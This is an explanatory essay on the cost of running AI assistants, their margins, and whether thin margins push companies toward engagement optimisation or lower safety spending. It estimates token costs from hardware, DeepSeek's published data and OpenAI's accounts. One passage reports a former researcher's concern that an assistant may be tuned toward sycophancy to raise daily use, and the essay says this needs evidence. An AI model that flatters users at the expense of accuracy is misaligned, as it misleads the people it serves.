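# What AI assistants cost to run, what they earn, and how the margin bears on their design and on safety spending

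## Why the cost of each answer matters

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a huge set of numbers that a company has adjusted, using vast amounts of text, until the model can produce useful text. The company pays a large amount for this adjustment, called training, before the first customer uses the model, and then a small amount each time somebody asks a question. Whether an answer makes or loses money depends on whether users, businesses or advertisers pay more than that small amount.

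Some critics, including former employees of the companies, suspect that what a company earns on each answer matters to people other than its shareholders. If it earns too little, it might make its assistant habit-forming, serve a cheaper model than the user expects, or spend less on safety. The critics may well be right, but their argument combines separate claims about accounting, motives and products, and people often support one of these claims with evidence about another.

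### Why an answer costs anything

A word processor is expensive to develop, but each additional copy costs the developer almost nothing because it runs on the buyer's own computer. The big AI assistants run on chips that their companies own or rent, and each question requires new computation.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The model handles text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word reply is about 1,000 tokens. To produce each token, which depends on the ones before it, the chips fetch a large share of the model's numbers from memory and do arithmetic with them. They also have to process the question and the earlier conversation. Many models write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before the visible answer, and these cost money whether or not the user sees them.

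*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research group Epoch, models this cost mathematically. It starts from physical limits: how fast chips do arithmetic, read memory and pass data to each other, and the delays along the way. On this account, a language model has no single cost per token. A company can process many users' requests together (batching) to spread the cost of reading the model's weights from memory, but each user then waits longer, so faster answers cost more.

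A company cannot stockpile tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in this market, points out that customers use up tokens as they buy them and cannot resell them. The cost per token falls as the company fills its chips, until it has none to spare. When chips are idle at three in the morning, an extra answer costs little beyond electricity, but at the busiest hour it may displace someone else's. The quoted "cost of an answer" is nearly always an average over quiet and busy hours.

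Web search also runs on the company's machines, but it costs much less. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said that a search costs Google next to nothing and brings in advertising money, while a prompt to a language model costs more. He gave no figure for either, but if he is right that a prompt costs more, growth in use helps an assistant's finances less than it helped a search engine's.

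### One month at an invented company

Suppose a small company called Wren runs one assistant. It has 100,000 free users, who each ask 50 questions a month, and 10,000 subscribers, who each pay $20 a month and ask 1,000 questions. Other businesses pay Wren $5 per million tokens to use the model through its API, which lets their programs send text to the model and get text back. Together they use 20 billion tokens a month. Processing a million tokens costs Wren $3. An average answer to a user takes 2,000 tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes, so it costs 0.6 cents.

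| | Tokens in the month | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 10 billion | $0 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Subscribers | 20 billion | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| API customers | 20 billion | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | 50 billion | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Staff at the US securities regulator explain the standard layout of such accounts in the SEC's *What is an income statement?* Revenue comes first. Then the company subtracts the direct expense of producing what it sold, which companies that sell services usually label cost of revenue, and what remains is gross profit. Wren's gross profit is $150,000, half its revenue, so its gross margin is 50 per cent. For software companies 60 to 80 per cent is typical, according to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*

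Wren's gross margin depends on how its accountants classify the cost of serving free users. If they count that $30,000 as marketing, on the grounds that free use brings in subscribers, the gross margin rises to 60 per cent, though total costs stay the same. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that a similar reclassification explains why two marketing figures reported for the same company seem inconsistent.

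Margin per user is the revenue from one user minus the cost of serving them, before research and overheads. Each month, a free user costs Wren 30 cents, while an average subscriber earns it a margin of $14. A subscriber who asks 5,000 questions in a month costs $30 to serve, so Wren loses $10.

Run rate is the number most likely to mislead a newcomer. It scales recent revenue up to twelve months. Suppose Wren's monthly revenue started at $80,000 in January and rose by $20,000 each month. If the month in the table is December, Wren can announce a run rate of $3.6 million, although it took in $2.28 million over the year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also distinguishes annualised sales from revenue. US accounting standards don't define run rate, and some companies annualise orders instead of revenue, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns.

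### Three questions about profit

People often treat three questions as one: whether the revenue from an answer covers the cost of serving it, whether a model earns back what it cost to develop, and whether the company makes a profit. For Wren, the answers can easily differ.

Wren makes money serving its model, but suppose it spent $900,000 developing it. At $150,000 a month in gross profit, Wren needs six months to earn that back. If a rival releases something better after four months and the customers leave, Wren ends up $300,000 short, even though the model made a gross profit every month. Sevilla and colleagues liken the most capable models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, so one has to know how long customers stay as well as the margin. The payback period also depends on which profit is counted. Wren spends $90,000 a month on salaries, marketing and offices, which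 leaves $60,000 and stretches the payback to fifteen months.

Wren also spends $400,000 a month on research and on training the next model, so it loses $340,000 in a month with a 50 per cent gross margin.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a larger version on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In his made-up example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, while the company spends $1 billion on a successor. The successor brings in $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on the one after. Each model looks like a good business, but the company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion. Amodei called the example cartoonish and assumed that inference costs would not wipe out each model's profit. They easily could, because at Wren's gross margin the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves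 $100 million, which only covers its training.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, uses simple arithmetic to show why fast growth produces losses. With a 50 per cent gross margin, a company can use half of its computing power to serve customers and earn enough to pay for the other half, which does research. Suppose the company will need three times as much computing next year, half of it to serve customers. If it wants to put that same amount into research today, research alone would take one and a half times all the computing it now has.

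On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on whether the company could stop training and collect the profit. Patel argued that without a next model the margin would last about two months, because a company can only charge for being better than the alternative. Amodei answered that spending on training must level off eventually, since it cannot outgrow the economy, and that three or four firms with very high costs of entry can keep moderate margins, as in cloud computing. Amodei's argument is about the industry's long run. For the present, Patel's seems stronger, and training the next model looks more like a cost of keeping customers than an optional investment.

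Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters "We're profitable on inference" and blamed training for the company's losses (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). A later Axios article, *Don't get used to cheap AI*, mixes up profit on answers with profit for the whole company. It says AI labs' margins are negative, but its evidence is one company's projected cash burn, which includes research, and another company's margin, which had turned positive by then. It also says the lab effectively loses money on every complex query. That may be true for some queries and some customers, but a company-wide loss cannot establish it.

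### From thin margins to a worse assistant

If answers earn little or lose money, managers may come under commercial pressure. They may respond by increasing use, cutting the cost of each answer, or cutting work that brings in no revenue, which includes much safety work.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing advertisements. In an essay syndicated by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, she grants that AI is expensive to run and does not think advertising is wrong in itself. But she fears that it will give the company strong reasons to override its own rules and will end in engagement optimisation, which means designing or training an assistant to increase how often or how long people use it. She adds that OpenAI reportedly optimises for daily users already, "likely" by encouraging sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with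 users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The claim that it does so through sycophancy needs evidence.

If each answer loses money, greater use increases the loss. Doubling use among Wren's free users would cost an extra 30 cents per user each month, and would pay off only if about one in fifty of them then subscribed. Unless greater use brings in subscriptions or advertising revenue, a company that loses money on each answer has good reason to ration its assistant, so its incentives depend heavily on how it charges.

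High margins also give a company more reason to chase sales. An extra dollar of sales is worth 20 cents to a company with a 20 per cent margin and 60 cents to one with a 60 per cent margin. In economists' standard formula for advertising, the share of revenue worth spending equals the margin on an extra sale times the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 per cent. If that percentage is 0.1, the company should spend 2 per cent of revenue at the lower margin and 6 per cent at the higher. Features that bring users back also cost money and increase sales, so the same reasoning applies to them fairly well.

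Thin margins would probably lead companies mainly to cut the cost of answers, through cheaper models, shorter replies and tighter usage limits. Optimising for engagement makes more sense where extra use is profitable. Finding a habit-forming assistant at a company with healthy margins would therefore count against thin margins as the explanation, though not against a commercial motive.

### What each link would need

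Testing the claim that margins are thin requires revenue and serving costs for the same months and the same users, including free users. Showing that thin margins create commercial pressure is harder, because the companies face plenty of pressure that has little to do with the margin on an answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has spoken, with unusual candor, of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear. But the pressure he describes comes from the need to keep revenue growing and survive among rivals, and he did not say that Anthropic had cut any safety work because of it.

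Contracts for future computing are another source of pressure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company that owes large sums to its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time, and *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's own warning to investors about this. If Wren owed $150,000 a month for chips regardless of its revenue, and lost a third of that revenue, its gross margin would fall from 50 to 25 per cent even if it produced each answer as efficiently as before. Falling behind in market share can create similar pressure. Altman predicted to reporters from Axios and elsewhere that companies behind in adoption would optimise for engagement, as the easiest way to catch up. He was talking about his competitors, so his prediction calls for some caution, but companies would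 have the motive he described at any margin.

Each suspected effect needs its own evidence. A training target that rewards use would be better evidence of engagement optimisation than heavy use, since people also return to things that help them. So would an experiment after which the company picked the version that people used more over the one that served them better. To show that cost-cutting has given users a worse model, one has to show that the model changed, or reasoned less, and that quality dropped, because better chips and software can lower costs without changing the answers. Whether safety work seems to be growing depends heavily on the measure. A safety budget can grow every year while shrinking as a share of spending, and staff numbers can rise while the time for testing before a release gets shorter.

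Company law might weaken the link between margins and safety spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements give managers grounds to refuse cuts to safety spending that would raise profits. But they don't set a safety budget, and managers could cut a lot while still meeting the duty to balance.

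Even when a change is proven, its cause may not have been money. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw, an outside tool for AI agents, on their flat-fee plans, and began charging for that use by the token. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, pointed to demand and limited capacity, but also said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Either a chip shortage or losses on heavy subscribers could explain the decision, and Cherny's statement partly supports both explanations.

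The best evidence of motive is an internal document or insider account that gives cost or revenue as the reason, ideally one from before the change. Without that, timing and comparison help. If Wren limited its subscribers but not its API customers, whose heavy use earns it money, the margin is the more likely reason. If it limited everyone at the busiest hours and lifted the limits once new chips arrived, it was probably short of chips.

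## Estimating the cost of an answer from the hardware up

Wren's cost of $3 per million tokens was a made-up number. Real companies rarely publish theirs, but an outsider can estimate it from what the chips cost and how fast they work. The procedure is to find the price of running a chip for an hour, then the tokens it can write per second at full load, then its utilisation (the share of that capacity in use), and finally the number of tokens in an answer. Price, speed and utilisation give the cost of a token:

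cost per token = hourly price / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $2 an hour, generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its users at full load, and runs at 30 per cent utilisation. At full load it would generate 3.6 million tokens an hour, so at 30 per cent it generates 1.08 million, at a cost of about $1.85 per million. A 500-token answer therefore costs about $0.0009, or roughly a tenth of a cent. If the model first generates 5,000 reasoning tokens, the total rises to 5,500 tokens and the answer costs about $0.010. Neither estimate includes the cost of processing the prompt.

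| Change to one input | Per million tokens | 500-token answer | With 5,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.85 | $0.0009 | $0.010 |
| Chip costs $4 an hour | $3.70 | $0.0019 | $0.020 |
| 2,000 tokens a second | $0.93 | $0.0005 | $0.005 |
| 200 tokens a second | $9.26 | $0.0046 | $0.051 |
| 90 per cent utilisation | $0.62 | $0.0003 | $0.003 |
| 10 per cent utilisation | $5.56 | $0.0028 | $0.031 |

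A million tokens costs about $56 with all the unfavourable values and 31 cents with all the favourable ones. Most of that range comes from speed and utilisation, which outsiders know least about.

### The price of an hour

Many estimates use a rental price of $2 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia chip still in wide use, but that was too low by late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November and the newer B200 at $9.52. At those prices, a B200 lowers the cost of a token only if it produces more than 3.2 times as many tokens per hour as an H100.

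The price also depends on the measure used. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Completed rentals are the better guide to what companies pay, though a large AI company with a long private contract may pay a different rate. Rents change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent, but by about the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

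For a company that owns its chips, the hourly cost is the purchase price spread over their working life, plus electricity. In *AI inference is obviously profitable* (2026), Sean Goedecke estimates this for four Nvidia A100s, an older chip, at $20,000 each. Over five years, the four chips cost about $1.80 an hour, and power and cooling add about 26 cents. He assumes that together they generate 2 million tokens an hour with a model of 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), so a million tokens costs about $1.

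That is a fair first estimate, but most of its simplifications lower the result. Goedecke assumes nearly full use, counts only output tokens, and leaves out servers, networking, buildings and staff. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same chips would cost over $3 per million tokens. Goedecke replies that lightly used chips last longer. That may be true, but even a lightly used chip loses value when a better one comes out. If the chips lasted three years, which he thinks is too short, his estimate would rise to about $1.65.

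### How fast a chip writes

The simplest version of Erdil's model counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. It assumes that the chip reads memory and does arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (size of model in bytes / memory speed) and (2 × number of parameters × requests in the batch / arithmetic speed)

An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. It reads the whole model for each token it writes to a single user, who therefore gets about 47 tokens a second. If the chip costs $2 an hour, those tokens cost nearly $12 per million. If 100 users share the chip, it still reads the model once per step but writes 4,700 tokens a second, and the cost falls to 12 cents per million. Beyond a batch of about 300 requests, the arithmetic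 takes longer than the reading, so a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

These figures assume ideal conditions. Erdil's full model includes delays and assumes that chips fall short of their advertised speeds. By that estimate, Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model of this size, costs 27 cents per million tokens when each user gets 107 tokens a second.

A company can make answers faster by splitting the model across several chips, so that each reads only a part. But the chips then have to exchange results many times for every token. In short conversations, the delays from these exchanges limit speed more than memory does, and beyond a certain number, adding chips makes answers slower. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cannot exceed about 215 tokens a second per user on H100s at any price. Fast service also often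 needs smaller batches.

Software can make a model both faster and cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, without changing the statistics of the output. Erdil finds that Llama 3.1 405B writes about twice as fast for the same cost per token if it accepts 80 per cent of the drafts. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision (quantisation) also saves money but may reduce quality. The software for running a new model can be very inefficient at first. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, found that engineers at the chipmaker AMD made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of the model's release. A speed measured in a model's first week may therefore be a poor guide to what the model costs to serve a month later.

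Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 "experts", or sub-networks, in each layer and uses 8 of them at a time, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. It reduces memory reading by less, because different users' tokens need different experts. If requests spread evenly across the experts, a batch of *b* requests uses a share 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*b* of them, which is 3 per cent for one request and 96 per cent for a hundred. Such a model is cheap to run only for a company with enough users to fill very large batches.

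Long conversations are also expensive because the chip has to read back intermediate results for every earlier token each time it writes a new one. It stores these results to avoid processing the whole conversation again. Batching lets users share each reading of the model, but not of the stored results, which are different for each conversation. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 36 gigabytes. With a chip at $2 an hour, the reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored results to about a sixth of the size, but this requires more arithmetic.

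Reading a prompt is cheaper than writing an answer because all the prompt's tokens already exist, so the chip can process them together. Erdil estimates that in short conversations, chips do 3 to 5 times as much useful arithmetic per second when reading as when writing. Prices follow a similar pattern. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, reports that Anthropic charged five times as much for writing as for reading with its Claude Opus 4.8 model, and that OpenAI charged six times as much for two of its models.

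### A check against DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek published its serving costs for the 24 hours ending on 28 February 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

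A server that was writing averaged 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. At $16 an hour per server, the formula gives $0.30 per million tokens. No extra allowance for utilisation is needed, because 14,800 already seems to be an average over busy and quiet hours. Dividing the day's tokens by the published speeds gives about 131 servers for writing and 95 for reading. Together these account for nearly all the servers DeepSeek reported, which confirms that the figure is an average.

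An estimate that leaves out prompts can miss much of the cost. By the same division, reading prompts took about 42 per cent of the servers, even though DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the input tokens stored from earlier requests and did not have to process them again. Dividing the whole bill by the number of tokens written gives $0.52 per million.

An outside team got similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 12 servers, each with eight H100s and each generating 22,300 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $0.20 per million tokens. DeepSeek's somewhat lower speed is believable because the H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to satisfy export rules.

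Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, assuming the same rent, is much higher, at $1.10 per million tokens. But he assumes that each user gets 116 tokens a second, while DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22. Much of the difference is probably because faster output costs more per token.

DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every token: $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million other input tokens, and $2.19 per million output tokens. The total is $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545 per cent of the cost. That percentage is so high partly because it compares profit with cost. As a share of revenue, the profit is 84.5 per cent, which is the gross margin.

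DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower. V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave discounts at night. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* points out that only API customers were paying at the time. DeepSeek did not disclose its actual revenue, but it needed only about 15 per cent of the theoretical revenue to cover the chips.

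The cost figure is also favourable to DeepSeek. At night the company moved servers from serving users to research and training, and stopped counting them as a serving cost. At the busiest time it used 278 servers. A company that had to pay for all 278 for the full 24 hours, with no other work for them, would have spent $106,752, or 23 per cent more.

### Models of unknown size

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the size of their best models, so outsiders have to guess how many tokens a chip can generate with them. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) starts from DeepSeek's $0.30 per million output tokens and adjusts it for a typical Western model. It assumes 1.5 to 10 times as much computation per token, chips that cost 1 to 4.5 times as much and work 1.5 to 4 times as efficiently, and utilisation of 35 to 80 per cent. Across 100,000 random combinations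 of these values, the median is $2.41, and four-fifths of the results fall between $1.17 and $4.73.

That calculation probably counts idle time twice, since DeepSeek's speed is already an average over the day. Removing the second allowance would lower the median by roughly two-fifths. But the $0.30 excludes the cost of reading prompts, which CodeSOTA estimates separately.

Rolfes puts the cost of serving a leading model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens, about three times CodeSOTA's median. At Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $25, Rolfes's midpoint implies a gross margin of 72 per cent and CodeSOTA's median implies 90 per cent. Both estimates suggest that Anthropic makes money on tokens it sells at list price, so the disagreement matters less for the most expensive models.

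Rolfes concludes that companies charging $4 to $6 per million output tokens sell below cost, but he applies the same $7 serving cost to every model on his list. That may overstate the cost of cheap models, which are often smaller and so cost less to run. Goedecke points out that anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, so competition should push the price towards the cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro sold for about 87 cents per million output tokens in 2026. Some sellers may accept losses to win customers, but DeepSeek's own figures make a price that low quite plausible without a subsidy.

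Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, avoids the problem of model size by starting from electricity. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he put the cost of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, which is best read as a yearly figure. Multiplying that by the megawatts a company uses to serve customers gives the yearly cost of serving them. This includes idle hours, because the company pays for the capacity whether or not anyone uses it.

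Patel's figure of $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt roughly matches chip rental prices. If a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a megawatt runs about 670 chips, and his figure comes to $1.70 to $2.60 per chip-hour. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens a megawatt produces, and Patel says the newest chips do 3 to 5 times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

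Patel also said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. With his cost figures, that gives a gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz notes. But $50 million was a high point, so this margin reflects good conditions rather than an average year. Patel thinks the leading companies would have to pay $25 million or more per megawatt to buy most of the world's computing by 2028. At $25 million, the same revenue would leave a margin of 50 per cent.

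### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

The price of a given level of ability can fall quickly. Tunguz gives the example of GLM-5.3-Flash, which matches Claude Opus 4.8's score on a widely used index of AI tests at a cost 90 to 97 per cent lower. GLM-5.3-Flash activates only 18 billion parameters for each token.

Spending has risen even though prices have fallen. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, the average price of a token there fell by 83 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Customers bought 44 times as many tokens, so they spent 7.6 times as much. Over the latest four-week comparison, however, token use rose 39 per cent and spending barely changed.

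A fall in the average price doesn't show that any particular model became cheaper to buy or to serve. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average fell 39 per cent from October to November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), which recorded list prices every day, shows that 83 per cent of 374 paid models kept the same price all month, and that price rises were almost as common as cuts. The average probably fell because customers moved to cheaper models.

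Much of the growth in tokens comes from agents, programs that use a model repeatedly to carry out a task. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, while agents' share rose from 19 to 79 per cent. Agents therefore used roughly 190 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and other uses grew about 12-fold. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so use by people chatting with an assistant may have grown much less.

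An agent uses so many tokens because it rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose it starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds another 1,000 to the record. At the fiftieth step it reads 50,000 tokens, which brings the total for the task to 1,275,000. If the company stores the earlier results, it has to process only about 50,000 of those tokens afresh, so storage greatly affects the cost of running agents. But the chip still has to read the stored results from memory whenever it generates a token. Leaving the prompt out of an estimate makes little difference for a short chat, but for an agent it can omit most of the tokens.

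Rolfes assumes that a typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. Suppose the cost of a token falls by 90 per cent while a user moves from 500-token answers to tasks like this one. Generating the output then costs 2.4 times as much per request. If the agent succeeds three times in four, it needs 1.33 attempts on average, which raises the figure to 3.2 times per completed task, excluding the cost of input tokens. The customer pays the extra cost if the company charges by the token, but the company pays it if it charges a flat fee.

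### Common errors

The most common error is to treat the list price as the cost. At $25 per million tokens, a 5,500-token answer from Claude Opus 4.8 has a list price of nearly 14 cents. The answer costs Anthropic about 4 cents to produce using Rolfes's midpoint, or a little over 1 cent using CodeSOTA's median. Many claims about what heavy subscribers cost contain the same error, because they add up the subscribers' tokens at API prices.

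People also take a speed from a benchmark, where the chips are always busy, and assume that a company's chips are just as busy. In the worked example, assuming full utilisation would give $0.56 per million tokens, less than a third of the right answer. The need for a correction depends on whether the published speed comes from a test at full load or from a day of real service.

Cost estimates based on the length of the visible reply leave out reasoning tokens, which would make the estimate in the worked example too low by a factor of eleven. The ratio of reasoning tokens to visible tokens varies widely between questions, so an average from simple chats is unsuitable for mathematics or programming.

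Mismatched units cause the largest mistakes. DeepSeek's users each saw about 21 tokens a second, while each chip generated 1,850 a second for all its users combined. Dividing the chip's hourly price by one user's speed would give about $26 per million tokens instead of $0.30. Published speeds are also often for a server of eight chips, and dividing the rent of one chip by the speed of all eight gives one-eighth of the true cost per token.

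## Reading the companies' accounts

Unlike the hardware method, which estimates what an answer should cost, a company's accounts record what it spent. The gross margin is the natural starting point for estimating a serving margin, but as with Wren's free users, it depends on how the company classified its costs. The same chips may serve paying customers, free users and a training run in a single day, and accountants have to divide the chips' cost between cost of revenue, marketing and research.

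Some companies also publish their total computing bill. That bill includes the cost of the computing used to serve users, however the accountants classify it, so the total is an upper limit on that cost.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI is still private. The best figures for it come from audited statements that Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified them.

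| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43 per cent, up from 28 per cent in 2024. Headlines used the net loss of $38.5 billion, which is a poor guide to the business because it includes most of a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' claims on the company, in the year it converted to a for-profit.

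Press reports also gave OpenAI a margin of about 33 per cent for 2025. Sevilla and colleagues interpret this as the share of revenue left after paying for all inference computing, which implies an inference cost of $8.8 billion. That is $1.3 billion more than OpenAI's entire audited cost of revenue. Either the $8.8 billion is too high or OpenAI records at least $1.3 billion of inference elsewhere in its accounts.

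The two measures moved in opposite directions in 2025. Earlier press figures for 2024, which Sevilla and colleagues also cite, imply a margin of 40 per cent, so OpenAI's margin fell by seven points on that measure but rose by fourteen on the audited one. Both trends may be real. If free use grew quickly and OpenAI kept much of the cost of that use out of cost of revenue, the audited margin could rise even as the cost of serving all users grew faster than revenue.

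### Where the free users went

According to figures from The Information that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. Free users therefore cost roughly $4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues infer that OpenAI counts this as sales and marketing, since free use is its main way of advertising. Their evidence is that two press reports disagree about OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in 2024. One put it at $300 million. The other reported $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described that as nearly double the 2024 total, which implies about $1 billion for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that only the larger figures include free users' computing.

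The audited figures fit this quite well. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, or $2.6 billion in 2025, which would normally count as cost of revenue under accounting rules. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users brings the total to $7.1 billion, close to the audited $7.5 billion. The $4 billion for free users would then fit within the $5.73 billion of sales and marketing, leaving $1.7 billion for sales staff and ordinary marketing.

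But Zitron also reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing. If the free users' $4 billion was in marketing, OpenAI must have bought about $3.5 billion of it from other suppliers, which is possible but odd in a year when half of its spending went to Microsoft. The press breakdown that gave $300 million for marketing in 2024 listed salaries separately, so it may have left out the sales staff, which could also explain the mismatch for that year.

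No published line shows how OpenAI divides the cost of free use between cost of revenue and marketing. Some of it is probably recorded outside cost of revenue, because the inference estimates are otherwise hard to reconcile with the audited total, but the Microsoft payments make it doubtful that all of it is in marketing. Anyone estimating OpenAI's margin should calculate it under several assumptions and state which one each figure uses.

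| What counts as the cost of serving, 2025 | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users only | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Audited cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Computing for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus $4 billion for free users, if it includes none of that | $11.5 billion | 12% |

The 66 per cent margin is the best guide to whether a typical subscription or API sale made money, though it leaves out Microsoft's share. The figures that include free users are more relevant to the claim that OpenAI was under pressure because its answers earned too little. All four margins are positive, so on these figures OpenAI's revenue covered the cost of its answers in 2025, perhaps narrowly.

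In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. "Adjusted" means the company left out some expenses, commonly pay in shares, so the full loss was probably larger. Readers cannot calculate the serving margin from these two figures, because a high or a low margin could produce the same loss. At a 43 per cent gross margin, OpenAI would have made $4.3 billion on its answers and spent $15.2 billion on everything else. At 12 per cent, it would have made $1.2 billion and spent $12.1 billion.

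### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sevilla and colleagues tried to match GPT-5's income with the research behind it. OpenAI's revenue is available only for the whole company, so they counted all its revenue between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

They estimate that OpenAI had revenue of $6.1 billion in those four months and costs of $4.3 billion for inference, $1.2 billion for staff (most of it shares), $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices, lawyers and administration. The gross margin was about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 25 to 45. After the other costs, but before research, OpenAI roughly broke even. Microsoft's share of the revenue then left it with a loss.

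These figures come from a revision dated 6 March 2026. The revision raised the inference cost published in January, based on new information. It also lowered the marketing cost by removing free users' computing, which was already counted under inference. People still quote the January figures, so it is worth checking which version a writer used.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the study's gross margin from the 33 per cent reported in the press. They assumed that inference spending rose and fell with revenue during the year, and added $200 million for servers and networking. Their result therefore does not independently confirm the press figure.

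For research, they counted what OpenAI spent between releasing o3, its previous reasoning model, in April and releasing GPT-5 in August, which they put at about $5.3 billion. GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit before its successor arrived, more than $3 billion too little to cover that spending. To earn back $5.3 billion on $6.1 billion of revenue, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 87 per cent.

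The audited accounts, which came out later, make the shortfall look bigger. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but the audited figure is $19.18 billion. Scaling up their estimate of research spending before GPT-5 in proportion gives $6.7 billion. Using the audited margin of 43 per cent instead of 30 per cent raises the gross profit to $2.6 billion, which leaves a gap of about $4 billion.

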